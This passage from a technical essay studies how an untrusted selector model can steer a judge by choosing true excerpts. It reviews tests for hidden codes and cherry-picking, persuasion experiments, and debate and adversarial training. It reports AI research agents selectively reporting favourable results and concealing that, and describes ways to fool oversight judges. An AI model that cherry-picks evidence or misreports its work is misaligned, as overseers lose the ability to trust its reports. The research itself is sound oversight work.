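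Anyone who saw those excerpts would be suspicious, so Zheng and colleagues next considered a version that looks reasonable. The selector passes on the review's three most positive words after a positive decision and its three most negative words after a negative one. A single network can then learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, leaving no separate component that visibly makes the decision first.

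Zheng and colleagues object to both versions because a black box makes the decision. The difference between the versions matters, though, when choosing a test. The first uses a hidden code, so a stranger who received its one word or two could make nothing of them. The second makes the selector look respectable by replacing the code with cherry-picking. A stranger who received "dull", "clumsy" and "tedious" would reach the selector's verdict at once, whatever else the review contained.

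Zheng and colleagues also disagreed with Jacovi and Goldberg about how to fix the problem. They wanted the selector to collect evidence without bias and leave the decision to the judge, and they argued that people must understand how it selects before they can accept its excerpts as explanations. They also objected that text with words blanked out is unlike anything the model has trained on, so its answers may be arbitrary. This objection is fair for small classifiers but has less force when the excerpt consists of whole pages and the judge is a person.

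### Predicting the verdict from the mask

The most direct test for a code is to throw the words away. The operator records which positions the selector chose in each document, trains a fresh model on these masks alone and sees how often it can predict the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg did this with the original method by Lei and colleagues and with FRESH:

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
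|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50% | 69% | 54% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Electronics reviews (Elec) | 50% | 61% | 58% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 25% | 41% | 35% |
| Findings of clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33% | 33% | 39% |

On the IMDB reviews, the verdict could be predicted 69% of the time from only the positions that the jointly trained selector marked. Training the selector and classifier in sequence reduced this to 54%. Accuracy remained above chance on every task, however, and on the clinical trials the FRESH masks predicted the verdict better than the older method's masks did. This is consistent with the classifier still learning from its selector's snippets.

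Even if a mask predicts the verdict, the judge may not rely on it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged. An honest selector can also produce a predictive mask. If unhappy reviewers save their complaints for the end, for example, the selector will mark the end of negative reviews more often. Chance is therefore a rather harsh baseline, and it would be fairer to compare the mask with information readily available in the full text.

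Their second experiment included a baseline of this sort, which tried to predict the verdict from each excerpt's length and its counts of commas, full stops, dashes, brackets, capital letters and a few other marks. On IMDB, these features scored 51% when taken from the full reviews, 52% from FRESH excerpts, and 58% from the jointly trained selector's excerpts. Selection had made them more informative than they were in the full reviews. But this experiment covers only the marks that someone thought to count, and there are unlimited possible arbitrary rules.

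The mask test is easy for most operators to run, since it needs only the selector's past choices and the resulting verdicts. If the guesser scores well, that is a reason to look at where the selections fall. A score near chance makes a code based on position unlikely, as long as the guesser is flexible enough and has seen enough cases.

### Rewording the record

A selector that chooses text for its meaning should make the same choice when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two selectors that had learned to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. One learned by trial and error on sampled masks, as in the original method, and the other used a smoother approximation that lets gradients pass through the selection.

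Their procedure replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. A language model proposed 30 words for the gap, and the program kept the most likely one that was also listed in a thesaurus, so "story" became "narrative" and "a piece of action" became "a slice of action". People checked 100 of these changes and found that 91 preserved the sentiment. In all 91, they thought the same excerpt would still justify the rating. The researchers then counted only the rewordings that left the model's own rating unchanged.

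The trial-and-error selector changed its selection after 22.6% of the rewordings, and the smoother selector after 33.5%. Most of the trial-and-error selector's changes involved the replaced word itself, but more than 70% of the smoother selector's changes involved other words, often five or more places away from it. The changes were spread over most of the sentences. The smoother selector was less stable even though it was more accurate, at 47.3% against 43.3%.

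Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to predict such behaviour. Graduate students with a background in machine learning studied ten real selections and tried to match selections to the original and the reworded sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. Some explained their answers in terms of grammar or unusual vocabulary, but these theories did not help.

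The study used small networks from around 2020, so its percentages are weak evidence of how a current language model would behave. The procedure is easy to reuse, since anyone can have a model paraphrase a record and run the selector again, but the result is harder to interpret. If the selection changes when the meaning hasn't, the selector might be using a code, or it might equally be showing the ordinary variation of a neural network choosing among several equally good phrases. A stable selection doesn't prove good faith either, because a selector that always looks for passes will find the same ones however the reports are worded.

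### Scoring the excerpt with an independent evaluator

The third test gives the excerpt to a second judge, the evaluator, that cannot know the code. Jethani and colleagues called theirs EVAL-X. During training, each part of each input is shown or hidden by coin toss, and the evaluator learns to predict the true answer from what remains. Because the coin tosses don't depend on the content, the pattern of gaps carries no information, and the evaluator has to learn what the visible parts themselves imply. The operator then runs the original judge and the evaluator on the same excerpts. If the judge is much more accurate, it must be getting information from the excerpts that their contents don't supply.

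The evaluator never trains on the selector's own excerpts, which matters because a model that does can learn the code. An earlier approach, ROAR, had this weakness because it retrained a model on the masked inputs to be evaluated.

On the handwritten digits, L2X fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, and two other jointly trained methods fell from about 93% to between 50% and 57%. Jethani and colleagues' replacement, REAL-X, trains its judge on random selections and trains the selector to work with that judge. It fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75% to 54%. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis, and REAL-X came first almost every time.

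In 2023, Hsia and colleagues tested whether a selector could encode its decision without being caught. They counted a method as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points below the judge's. Their first scheme takes a classifier's verdict on a film review and outputs the words in the review that are most typical of that verdict in the training data. This scheme was caught only when the excerpts were very short. The full system was right 92.5% of the time. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time on average when given ten words per review, just within the limit, and 92.4% of the time when given 100.

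Hsia and colleagues' second scheme queries the evaluator and outputs any single word that makes it return the desired verdict. With full access to the evaluator, this exactly matches the original accuracy. For the case without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and had them vote on the words. The resulting excerpts passed the accuracy test once they were 50 words long.

Hsia and colleagues presented this as a failure of the test on its own terms, because EVAL-X was supposed to detect encoded decisions. EVAL-X immediately exposed the use of pixel position, which means nothing to an outsider. Words typical of negative reviews, however, suggest a negative review to any reader, including the evaluator. The schemes passed because they cherry-picked material that persuades an independent reader instead of using a private code.

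The same paper raised a problem with comprehensiveness, the fall in the judge's confidence when the excerpt is removed. Hsia and colleagues gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognises whether the input is a whole review, a set of highlighted words or the leftover text. Every prediction and highlight on whole reviews stayed the same, but on leftovers the classifier reported no confidence in its original answer. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. With the same detector, highlights chosen at random scored 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it. The trick requires tampering with the judge, so it does not threaten an operator whose judge has not been altered. But a good comprehensiveness score is little use if anyone has trained the judge to achieve one.

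### Measuring what the choice gives away

The fourth test uses Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of label leakage, in which a selector leaks if its choice of parts is itself evidence about the answer. They also define feature leakage, in which the choice is evidence about the parts left out.

For a small enough problem, one can calculate the best accuracy any selector could reach without leaking and treat anything better as proof of leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues built such a problem from ten binary digits. To get the answer, they multiplied the digits in five pairs, added the products and squared the sum. They then computed the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of digits shown that was achievable without leakage. L2X, REAL-X and two other published methods all exceeded that limit. One of them predicted every answer perfectly from two digits, though two digits cannot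 determine the sum of five products.

It is surprising that REAL-X was among them, because its judge trains on random selections and so cannot have learned a code. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still lists it as a method that avoids leakage. The disagreement is largely about what "leakage" means. Ellinson and colleagues mean that the judge exploits the pattern of gaps, which separate training does prevent. Oosterhuis and colleagues mean that the selection depends on what the selector left out, whether or not the judge has learned to detect this. A selector that knows the right answer can look for digits whose ordinary reading suggests it, and will then beat the optimum without any code. REAL-X probably did this, which amounts to cherry-picking in favour of the right answer.

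Ellinson and colleagues propose keeping joint training but filling the gaps with values drawn at random from the rest of the data, so the judge cannot easily tell which values are real. This suits tables of measurements but would be strange for a file of test reports, because the judge would read invented results among the true ones and nobody could later use the excerpt as a record of the evidence.

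Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned essentially the same idea into a score that does not require solving the whole problem in advance. One of their examples has three yes-or-no items, which I will recast as two witnesses' statements and a note recording which witness was present. The statement of the witness who was present matches the right answer 90% of the time, and the other statement is worthless. The selector reads the note but shows the judge only the statement of the witness who was present.

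A reader who sees one statement and doesn't know how the selector works should be 70% confident in it, because there is an even chance that this witness was absent. But the statement is right 90% of the time. The first three tests reveal little of this. The leftover material (the absent witness and the note) contains no information about the answer, so scores based on removing the excerpt are perfect. An evaluator like EVAL-X will accept the statement and be right 90% of the time, the same as a judge that had learned the selector's habit, so its accuracy doesn't drop. The omission is visible only in the gap between the reader's 70% confidence and the statement's 90% accuracy.

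To measure that gap, Puli and colleagues train a model to guess from the contents of some set of parts whether the selector would have chosen that set. They then check how much better the guesses become when the model also knows the answer. If the answer helps, the choice carries information about it. Their combined score subtracts a penalty for this from the evaluator's score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (information that the choice adds about the answer)

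The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives the true answer, so guessing between two equally likely answers scores −0.69. In the experiments, α was 20, and a total below −0.69 indicated that the selector's choice of evidence was revealing information about the answer.

They applied this to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, using artificial reviews. Each review had one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to swap the adjectives. The model had to give the sentiment about the film and pick out all the words it had relied on. It scored −2.78. In more than 70% of cases, it picked the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. For example, if the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", it picked "hollow". If the review then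 swapped the adjectives, it picked "resplendent" without including the instruction to swap them. Telling the model to include everything it had used made no evident difference.

Tight length limits seem to encourage this kind of omission. When Jethani and colleagues let REAL-X choose how many items to show, it always included the item that determined which others mattered, while the jointly trained methods included it 24% to 62% of the time. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one item, it dropped that item for at least 80% of the inputs. If an operator allows a selector only three sentences, it will probably drop qualifications and cross-references first.

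The theorem of Oosterhuis and colleagues also gives a quick way to show that a selector violates the definition, which is to find two records that agree on the selected parts but on which the selector is not equally likely to choose those parts. An operator can edit a passage that the selector left out, run the selector again and see whether its choice changes. But almost any useful selector will fail this test. An honest one that finds a retraction on page 300 will show that page instead of the claim it would otherwise have shown, which is what the operator wants.

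So the definition covers cherry-picking in principle, but it also flags much else. To tell how harmful a violation is, the operator has to measure how much the selector's choices change the probability of the right answer, which requires many records with known right answers.

### Cherry-picking that all four tests miss

Suppose a selector handles files of 20 test reports each, and half the files come from safe systems. In 99 files out of 100, it shows four reports chosen at random. In the other one, it searches for passes and shows four chosen at random from those it finds.

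The selector's masks carry no information about the verdict, because every set of four report numbers is equally likely whatever the verdict is. Rewording the reports does not change which of them are passes, so the selection stays the same if the random draws do. An evaluator trained on random selections interprets four passes the same way a trusting judge does, so the two will be equally accurate.

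The definition of leakage does apply to this selector. Four passes justify 83.5% confidence that the system is safe if they were picked at random, and 82.7% if this selector chose them. An operator would need about 8,000 files to tell these figures apart with reasonable assurance, all of them files in which the selector showed four passes and someone had established whether the system was really safe. If the selector searches for passes only in files unlike those in the test, no number of test files will reveal a difference. When it does search, the judge will still be 84% confident where only 50% is justified.

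## Measuring how far selection alone can move the judge

If a selector cherry-picks only in rare files, its past choices contain too little evidence for an operator to detect it. The operator can still measure how much damage such a selector could do, because the damage depends on the judge and the records, and the operator can test them with a selector that is openly trying to mislead.

The test needs records with known right answers. The operator keeps the judge fixed. For every possible answer to each question, right or wrong, a selector looks for the excerpt most likely to make the judge give that answer, within the usual length limit. The judge reads each excerpt separately, and the operator counts how often it gives the assigned answer, separately for right and wrong answers. The judge also answers every question without an excerpt, because it may favour some answers before it reads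 anything. Subtracting this baseline from the rate for wrong answers shows how far selection alone can push the judge towards a mistake.

The files of 20 test reports are an extreme case. Four reports chosen from the file with 12 passes and 8 failures can leave the trusting judge at either 84% or 0.4% confidence in "safe". A typical safe system's file has 18 passes and 2 failures, and the judge can still be at 84% after seeing four passes or 6% after seeing only the two failures. If the judge calls a system safe whenever its confidence is above 50%, the verdict always matches the selector's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and so gives no information about the system.

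A high score with a helpful selector cannot rule this out. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language-model judge checked 166 answers against their source. When it saw only the relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall, the share of target cases it caught (0.908 against 0.927). This is good evidence that a judge can work from a short excerpt when someone has picked the relevant sentences. The trusting judge in the example would also do well with a helpful selector, because the selector would show it passing results from safe systems and failing results from unsafe ones.

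The result depends on the selector the operator uses. A stronger selector may move the judge where a weak one fails, so the measured rate is a lower limit on what an untrusted model could do. The result also gives an informal idea of soundness, which is how often the judge avoids a wrong answer when a hostile selector chooses the excerpt.

### One sentence for each answer

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) ran the first full version of this test in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. To find the strongest evidence for any answer to a question about a passage, they assigned one selector to each answer option. Their questions came from two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four options per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three options. Teachers wrote the wrong options to be plausible.

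The selectors build an excerpt one sentence at a time. At each step, a selector with answer i adds

next sentence = the sentence s that maximises p(i | sentences chosen so far + s, question, options)

where p is the judge's probability. This rule is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next sentence without planning ahead. The "search" agents apply it literally by trying every sentence on the judge. The "learned" agents are networks that predict how each sentence would affect the judge, so they don't need to query it when they choose. Neither kind needs to know the right answer. The judges ranged from simple measures of word similarity to BERT, a language model from 2018.

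Perez and colleagues then replaced the judge with people, who saw the question, the options and a single sentence. They used 100 questions from each dataset and collected five responses for every combination of question, answer and selector. The table gives the percentage of responses that matched the selector's answer.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
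|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| Human annotators | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search agent, averaged word vectors | 74.2 | 24.7 | 75.6 | 24.5 |
| Search agent, smaller BERT | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search agent, larger BERT | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent predicting the judge's probability | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

On RACE, one genuine sentence chosen by the learned agent almost doubled how often people chose a given wrong answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%. Right answers were easier to support, and the rate at which people chose them rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. The agent was about as persuasive as the human annotators for both. The wrong-answer figure is an average over three wrong options. A selector whose only goal was to mislead the reader could pick whichever option had the best evidence, so its success rate would probably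 be higher.

These figures also let us estimate how often an answer is right when a reader agrees with the selector. Suppose a selector supports the right answer half the time and a random wrong one the other half. On RACE, people who saw no sentence would agree with it fairly often by chance, and the answer would be right in 77% of those cases. People who saw the learned agent's sentences would agree much more often, but the answer would be right in only 71% of those cases. On DREAM, the share would instead rise from 60% to 68%. With 100 questions per dataset, the six-point fall on RACE could be sampling noise, but it is a reminder that an excerpt can make a judge more willing to accept an answer without making that acceptance more reliable.

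In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss how machines will change over the next 50 years, and the question asks what they are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. For each option, the search agent found a sentence that made the larger BERT more than 99% confident in it. All three excerpts would pass a sufficiency check, though only the last option is right.

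Search agents were especially good at convincing the model they had queried, sometimes with sentences that people found unconvincing. On RACE, the learned agents did better with people than the search agents that queried the same BERT model. Perez and colleagues suggest that sentences that exploit a quirk of one judge are hard to predict without querying it. The learned agents' choices also worked on other models, which picked the supported answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Operators therefore can't assume they are safe just because the selector has no access to the judge.

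The two-sided rates also help explain how accurately people answered when they saw the sentences selected for all the answers together. On DREAM, these pools contained about 2 of the 12 sentences in a dialogue. People who read them were right 83.8% of the time when the agents had searched with the smaller BERT, but only 75.0% of the time when the agents had used the larger one. When sentences were selected for their similarity to the question, without using the answers, people were right 79.1% of the time. Perez and colleagues point out that the larger BERT was better at finding support for wrong answers and worse at finding it for right ones. It was also more accurate at answering the exam questions, so a model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how safe it is as a selector.

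Weak judges could still gain from such pools. A BERT model trained only on short RACE passages scored 44.1% on long passages when it read them in full and about 50% when it read only the sentences the competing selectors chose.

### Which questions are at risk

Perez and colleagues had first tried SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from the passage, and the agents learned to convince the judge only when supporting the correct answer. In such datasets, some questions have only one possible candidate. If a question asks when something happened and the passage contains a single date, an agent supporting a different date has no evidence to show the judge.

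Questions are at risk when the record contains material that seems to support a wrong answer, as when a question asks for an interpretation or a teacher has written tempting alternatives. However, the SQuAD trials were preliminary and used small models on short passages, whereas a company's correspondence contains hundreds of dates, most of which could answer some question if it were read carelessly.

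*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often true statements move a language model to the wrong answer. It paired each of 959 multiple-choice questions with a true statement about a different year or place, or about a namesake. For example, a question may ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 while a clearly dated statement gives the wage for 2016. Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions with and without the statements. When a model had answered correctly without the statement, adding it moved the model to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. The rate was about 8% for one set of questions about places and 74% for questions about namesakes.

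Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which would inflate the figure. When Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right under three different orderings of the options, the rate in a 200-question subset fell from about 28% to 18%. But they chose one statement per question according to a fixed design, and a selector that searched a long record for the most misleading fact might do considerably better.

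Almost all the harm came from leaving out the correct fact. When the models also saw that fact, they chose the wrong answer only 0.9% of the time. When they did not see it, they identified 62.4% of the statements, in a separate request, as not applying to the question, but still gave the wrong answer on about a fifth of those questions. An instruction to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain cut wrong answers to 15.1%. It also cut correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained on more than three-quarters of the questions. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining responses together. A steering test should do the same, because otherwise a judge that never answers would appear completely resistant to steering.

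### Language models that choose and arrange

In the experiments above, researchers or small networks chose the evidence. In recent work, language models choose it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, formally defined the attacker's aim as picking an ordered set of true fragments that makes a fabricated explanation look more probable than the real one. They found that reasoning models were more susceptible than base models, perhaps because reasoning models do more to connect the fragments.

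*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the group's larger study, used 1,090 rumours from six news events. One model wrote a narrative from truthful material, a second divided it into posts and ordered them, and a third checked the facts and asked for revisions. The posts never presented the rumour as established. A reader model first interpreted the feed without knowing the rumour and then judged whether the feed supported it. For the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene early on and later reported his death, and the reader concluded that he had been the first victim. Twelve of the 14 reader models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five readers voted or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the feed.

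The headline rate overstates what selection alone can do, because the models also reworded and ordered the fragments, and because the rate counts every acceptance without subtracting how often a reader would accept the rumour with nothing to read. The study is better evidence that the selector's effort matters. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single model with one prompt. An operator who tests a pipeline with a quick prompt such as "choose evidence for answer B" could easily conclude that the judge is safer than it is.

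Models also select favourable evidence when nobody has assigned them an answer. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Both systems use a reward that includes results on the test data to decide which experiments to report. They systematically favoured experiments with strong test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. A language model that looked for this and three other flaws was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

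*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports something similar from InnovationEval, a test of AI research agents. The agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluators removed selection beyond what the task allowed. Numbering the submitted results would not have exposed the selection, since the agents produced the evidence themselves.

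### Varying the pressure on the selector

A 2026 image experiment varied the selector's effort from random choice to a perfect search. It reworks a 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed pixels to a judge. Each image belongs to one of ten classes and is divided into 36 cells. The judge sees four of them. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The judge is a small network trained to classify images from four random cells, and it stays frozen throughout. The selector names a class and shows the judge four cells, both chosen only to maximize the judge's confidence in that class. It ranks every set of four cells by the judge's confidence and picks at random from the k best, a technique called quantilization. With k = 1 the selector always shows the most convincing cells, and with k = 58,905 it shows random ones. It names the class with the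 highest average confidence over that class's k best sets.

The experimenters measured selection accuracy, which is how often the selector names the true class, and judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's top class is the true one after it sees the cells. They considered selection accuracy more important because people would use the selector's answer in practice. In this experiment, selection accuracy also measures how often the most persuasive answer is correct.

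The experiments used three image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, and CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also used an adjusted version of each, with the simple statistical differences between classes removed so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four cells to lower the judge's confidence in the selector's class. The debate column below shows results for the version in which the selector and opponent took turns choosing one cell at a time.

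| Images | Judge's accuracy, random cells | Judge's accuracy, helpful selector | Lone selector's answer, random cells | Lone selector's answer, perfect search | Debate answer, perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 99.2% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, adjusted | 58.0% | 99.7% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 90.5% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, adjusted | 55.6% | 96.8% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
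| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 70.2% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | 31.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The helpful selector chooses cells to convey the answer that a classifier with access to the full image would give. On the adjusted clothing images, the judge was right 96.8% of the time with this selector, while the answer of the selector that chose cells only to be convincing was right 50.6% of the time. The judge and the number of cells were the same in both cases. An operator who had tested only the helpful selector would have had no warning of the lower figure.

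As the pressure on the lone selector rose from random to perfect search, the accuracy of the class it named fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. On five of the six, the judge's accuracy first rose, because the selector was finding more informative cells, and then fell as the selector began to exploit the judge's mistakes. On the adjusted clothing images, the judge's accuracy rose from 55.6% with random cells to a peak of 63.2%, then fell to 50.6%. During the first part of that climb, an operator who watched only the judge's accuracy would have thought a stronger selector was an improvement, although the selector's answers were already getting worse.

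Accuracy under debate stayed roughly flat as pressure increased. At full pressure, debate's answers were between 4.0 points less accurate and 1.8 points more accurate than the answers chosen with random cells, and 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than the lone selector's. With equally capable players, debate never beat the random-cell answers by more than 2.9 points at any level of pressure. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mainly kept the selector away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. A stronger opponent made the selector's named class slightly more accurate on nearly every image set, but it lowered the judge's accuracy because half of the cells were now chosen to create doubt. With each method at its best level of pressure, the judge was more accurate with the lone selector on four of the six image sets.

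The random-cell answers are hard to beat because a selector with no pressure names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 sets of cells. For digits, the judge is right only 60.6% of the time on one random set, but the class it favours on average is right 93.5% of the time. The experimenters warn that averaging works here because random cells are informative in images. The same may not be true of documents. Random lines from a book will rarely answer a specific question, and an average of readers' guesses from such lines may favour the wrong answer. Random excerpts from a file of test reports would be more informative than random excerpts from several years of letters between two firms.

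### What changed when the judge learned how the cells were chosen

In the second half of the experiment, the judge learned from the cells that the selector showed it. After each training step, the selector searched again for the cells most convincing to the updated judge. Every method could try 1,296 candidate choices per image.

The lone selector now did well when the judge could see which class it had named, with both kinds of accuracy at 94.4% on digits and 75.5% on the adjusted clothing images. The best debate results on the same images were 94.1% and 76.2%, so adding an opponent made no meaningful improvement. The judge had mostly learned to believe the selector, but it lowered the selector's score when the cells showed that a claim was false, so naming the true class was the selector's best choice in most cases.

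These figures are not directly comparable with those for the frozen judge, because this selector searched only about 2% of the possible sets of cells and the judge's network was different. In a further run on the adjusted clothing images, with a judge trained for each selector, increasing the number of sets a lone selector could search from 324 to 1,296 raised the share of correct answers from 73.6% to 76.6%. On CIFAR-10, going from 144 to 1,296 sets raised it from 44.9% to 47.0%. More search therefore improved answers when the judge was trained for the selector, although it had made them worse when the judge treated the cells as randomly chosen. This agrees with the theory of Di Tillio and colleagues.

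The debate rules also affected the judge's accuracy. Under one rule, both players named a class and competed over the difference between the judge's confidence in each. They often named the same class, which made the difference zero and left neither with a reason to show useful cells. When the judge could not see the named classes, its accuracy on digits dropped to about 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random cells. Making the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible avoided this problem, and accuracy with two turns was 87.8%. Under the same conditions, the judge reached 95.8% with a lone selector.

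Knowing who had chosen each cell also helped the judge when it couldn't see the selector's class. In the version where the opponent only criticised, accuracy on digits was 92.3% with this information and 87.0% when the experimenters shuffled the cells. The gap nearly vanished when the judge could see the class. Letting the players attach a one-bit signal to every cell barely changed accuracy, and they mostly used it to repeat the class the judge could already see.

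In one design, the experimenters trained the judge only to say whether the selector's claim was correct, instead of giving a probability for every class. In ten of 13 versions, the selector's answers fell to chance, although the judge's training error kept improving. The judge had become good at its task, but that task no longer encouraged the selector to tell the truth. An operator who trains a judge should therefore keep checking the selector's answers against known correct ones.

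### Judges that could decline to take a side

Most of these experiments made the judge choose an answer. A judge that can reply that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient should be harder to steer, if it gives those replies when it should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether language models do this, using claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough evidence. On 150 claims labeled as conflicting, a panel of three models returned "supported" or "refuted" 18.7% of the time. Four newer models, judging individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims.

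The evidence on the claim that face masks cause hypoxia generally refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel read both parts and returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The judges saw all the evidence that human annotators had collected, with no selector involved, so the cherry-picking was their own. A hostile selector may therefore not have to hide every unfavourable passage, because a judge can read one and still return a one-sided verdict. The rates are also lower than an ordinary prompt would produce, because Xu's prompt described the conflicting verdict in detail, told the judges not to replace it with "refuted", and gave three examples of its use. With a prompt that only named the four verdicts, the newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. All these figures rely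 on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not have independently confirmed.

The "not enough evidence" verdict matters even more for a judge that reads excerpts, because it is often the correct response to a few favourable passages from a long record. The judges also underused this verdict. The newer models took a side on 9% to 29% of the claims the dataset labels this way, though there were only 35. On a second, artificial dataset, three of the four took a side more often when evidence was missing than when it conflicted.

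Xu also tested whether the judges had missed the conflicts. In a new conversation, each model received the same evidence and had to say whether it contained material on both sides, with a quotation for each. Two of the four models answered reliably enough for their results to be informative. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where they had correctly taken a side, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The test cannot prove that a model was aware of the conflict when it gave its verdict. But in another condition, the models listed the evidence for and against each claim before deciding. In about two-thirds of the cases where these two models wrongly took a side, their lists contained evidence against that side.

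Confidence was little help in finding these errors. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it rightly did, so any threshold that removed most of the errors would also remove many sound verdicts. In 13 of 27 wrong verdicts, one of the three judges declined to take a side, but the other two outvoted it. Returning "conflicting" whenever any judge did so cut the panel's error rate on these claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but lowered its accuracy on claims with clear evidence from 78% to 67%.

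## Training the judge against a hostile selector

In most of the experiments so far, the judge stayed the same while selectors searched for excerpts that would mislead it. An operator can also train the judge on the excerpts such a search finds. One selector looks for excerpts that lead the judge to the right verdict, and another looks for excerpts that lead it to a wrong one. The judge isn't told which selector chose the excerpt. If a kind of excerpt appears as often for wrong answers as for right ones, trusting it doesn't make the judge more accurate, so the judge learns to stop trusting it.

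Suppose that a selector may show the judge up to 16 reports from each file of 20 test reports, and that the judge may answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". The judge could learn to accept 16 passes as proof of "safe", accept five failures as proof of "unsafe", and answer "don't know" otherwise. Every file contains either at least 16 passes or at least five failures, never both. A helpful selector then gets the right verdict for 95.7% of safe systems and 94.9% of unsafe ones. A hostile selector gets a wrong verdict for the remaining 4.3% of safe systems and 5.1% of unsafe ones.

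Completeness is how often the judge reaches the right answer from a helpful selector's excerpts. Here it is about 95%, as is soundness against a hostile selector. An operator needs both figures, because a judge that never answers has perfect soundness.

If the selector may show only four reports, a sound judge can never give a safe system the verdict "safe". A hostile selector can find four passing reports in the file of practically every unsafe system, so the judge must not accept four passes as sufficient evidence of safety, even when the system is safe.

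### One selector for each side

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of training for text classifiers. The aim was to find the evidence for either verdict on a review, much as a person lists pros and cons. The method trains two selectors and a judge for each verdict. For "positive", a factual selector takes excerpts from positive reviews, and a counterfactual selector takes excerpts from negative ones. Both are trained to convince the judge that their review is positive, while the judge estimates the probability that the excerpt came from the factual selector. The three networks for "negative" work the same way.

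The best possible judge in this game follows Bayes' rule:

confidence in "positive" = p × f / (p × f + n × c)

Here p and n are the shares of positive and negative reviews, f is how often the factual selector shows this excerpt from a positive review, and c is how often the counterfactual selector shows it from a negative one. The formula gives the belief of a judge who knows how both selectors choose. For four passing test reports, f and c would be nearly equal, and the judge would stay at 50%.

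The counterfactual selector does best by making c match f, but it can only show words that its review contains. Nearly every review contains a comma, so if the factual selector shows commas, the counterfactual selector can too, and the judge can't use them to tell positive reviews from negative ones. If "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the counterfactual selector can show it at most 5% of the time. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the judge can then be 86% confident that a review is positive when it sees the word. The factual selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews, and a hidden code made of punctuation no longer works.

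Chang and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which the words of a review are independent of one another given its verdict, and the selector chooses each word independently. Real sentences violate both assumptions, since a "not" can reverse the meaning of the word after it.

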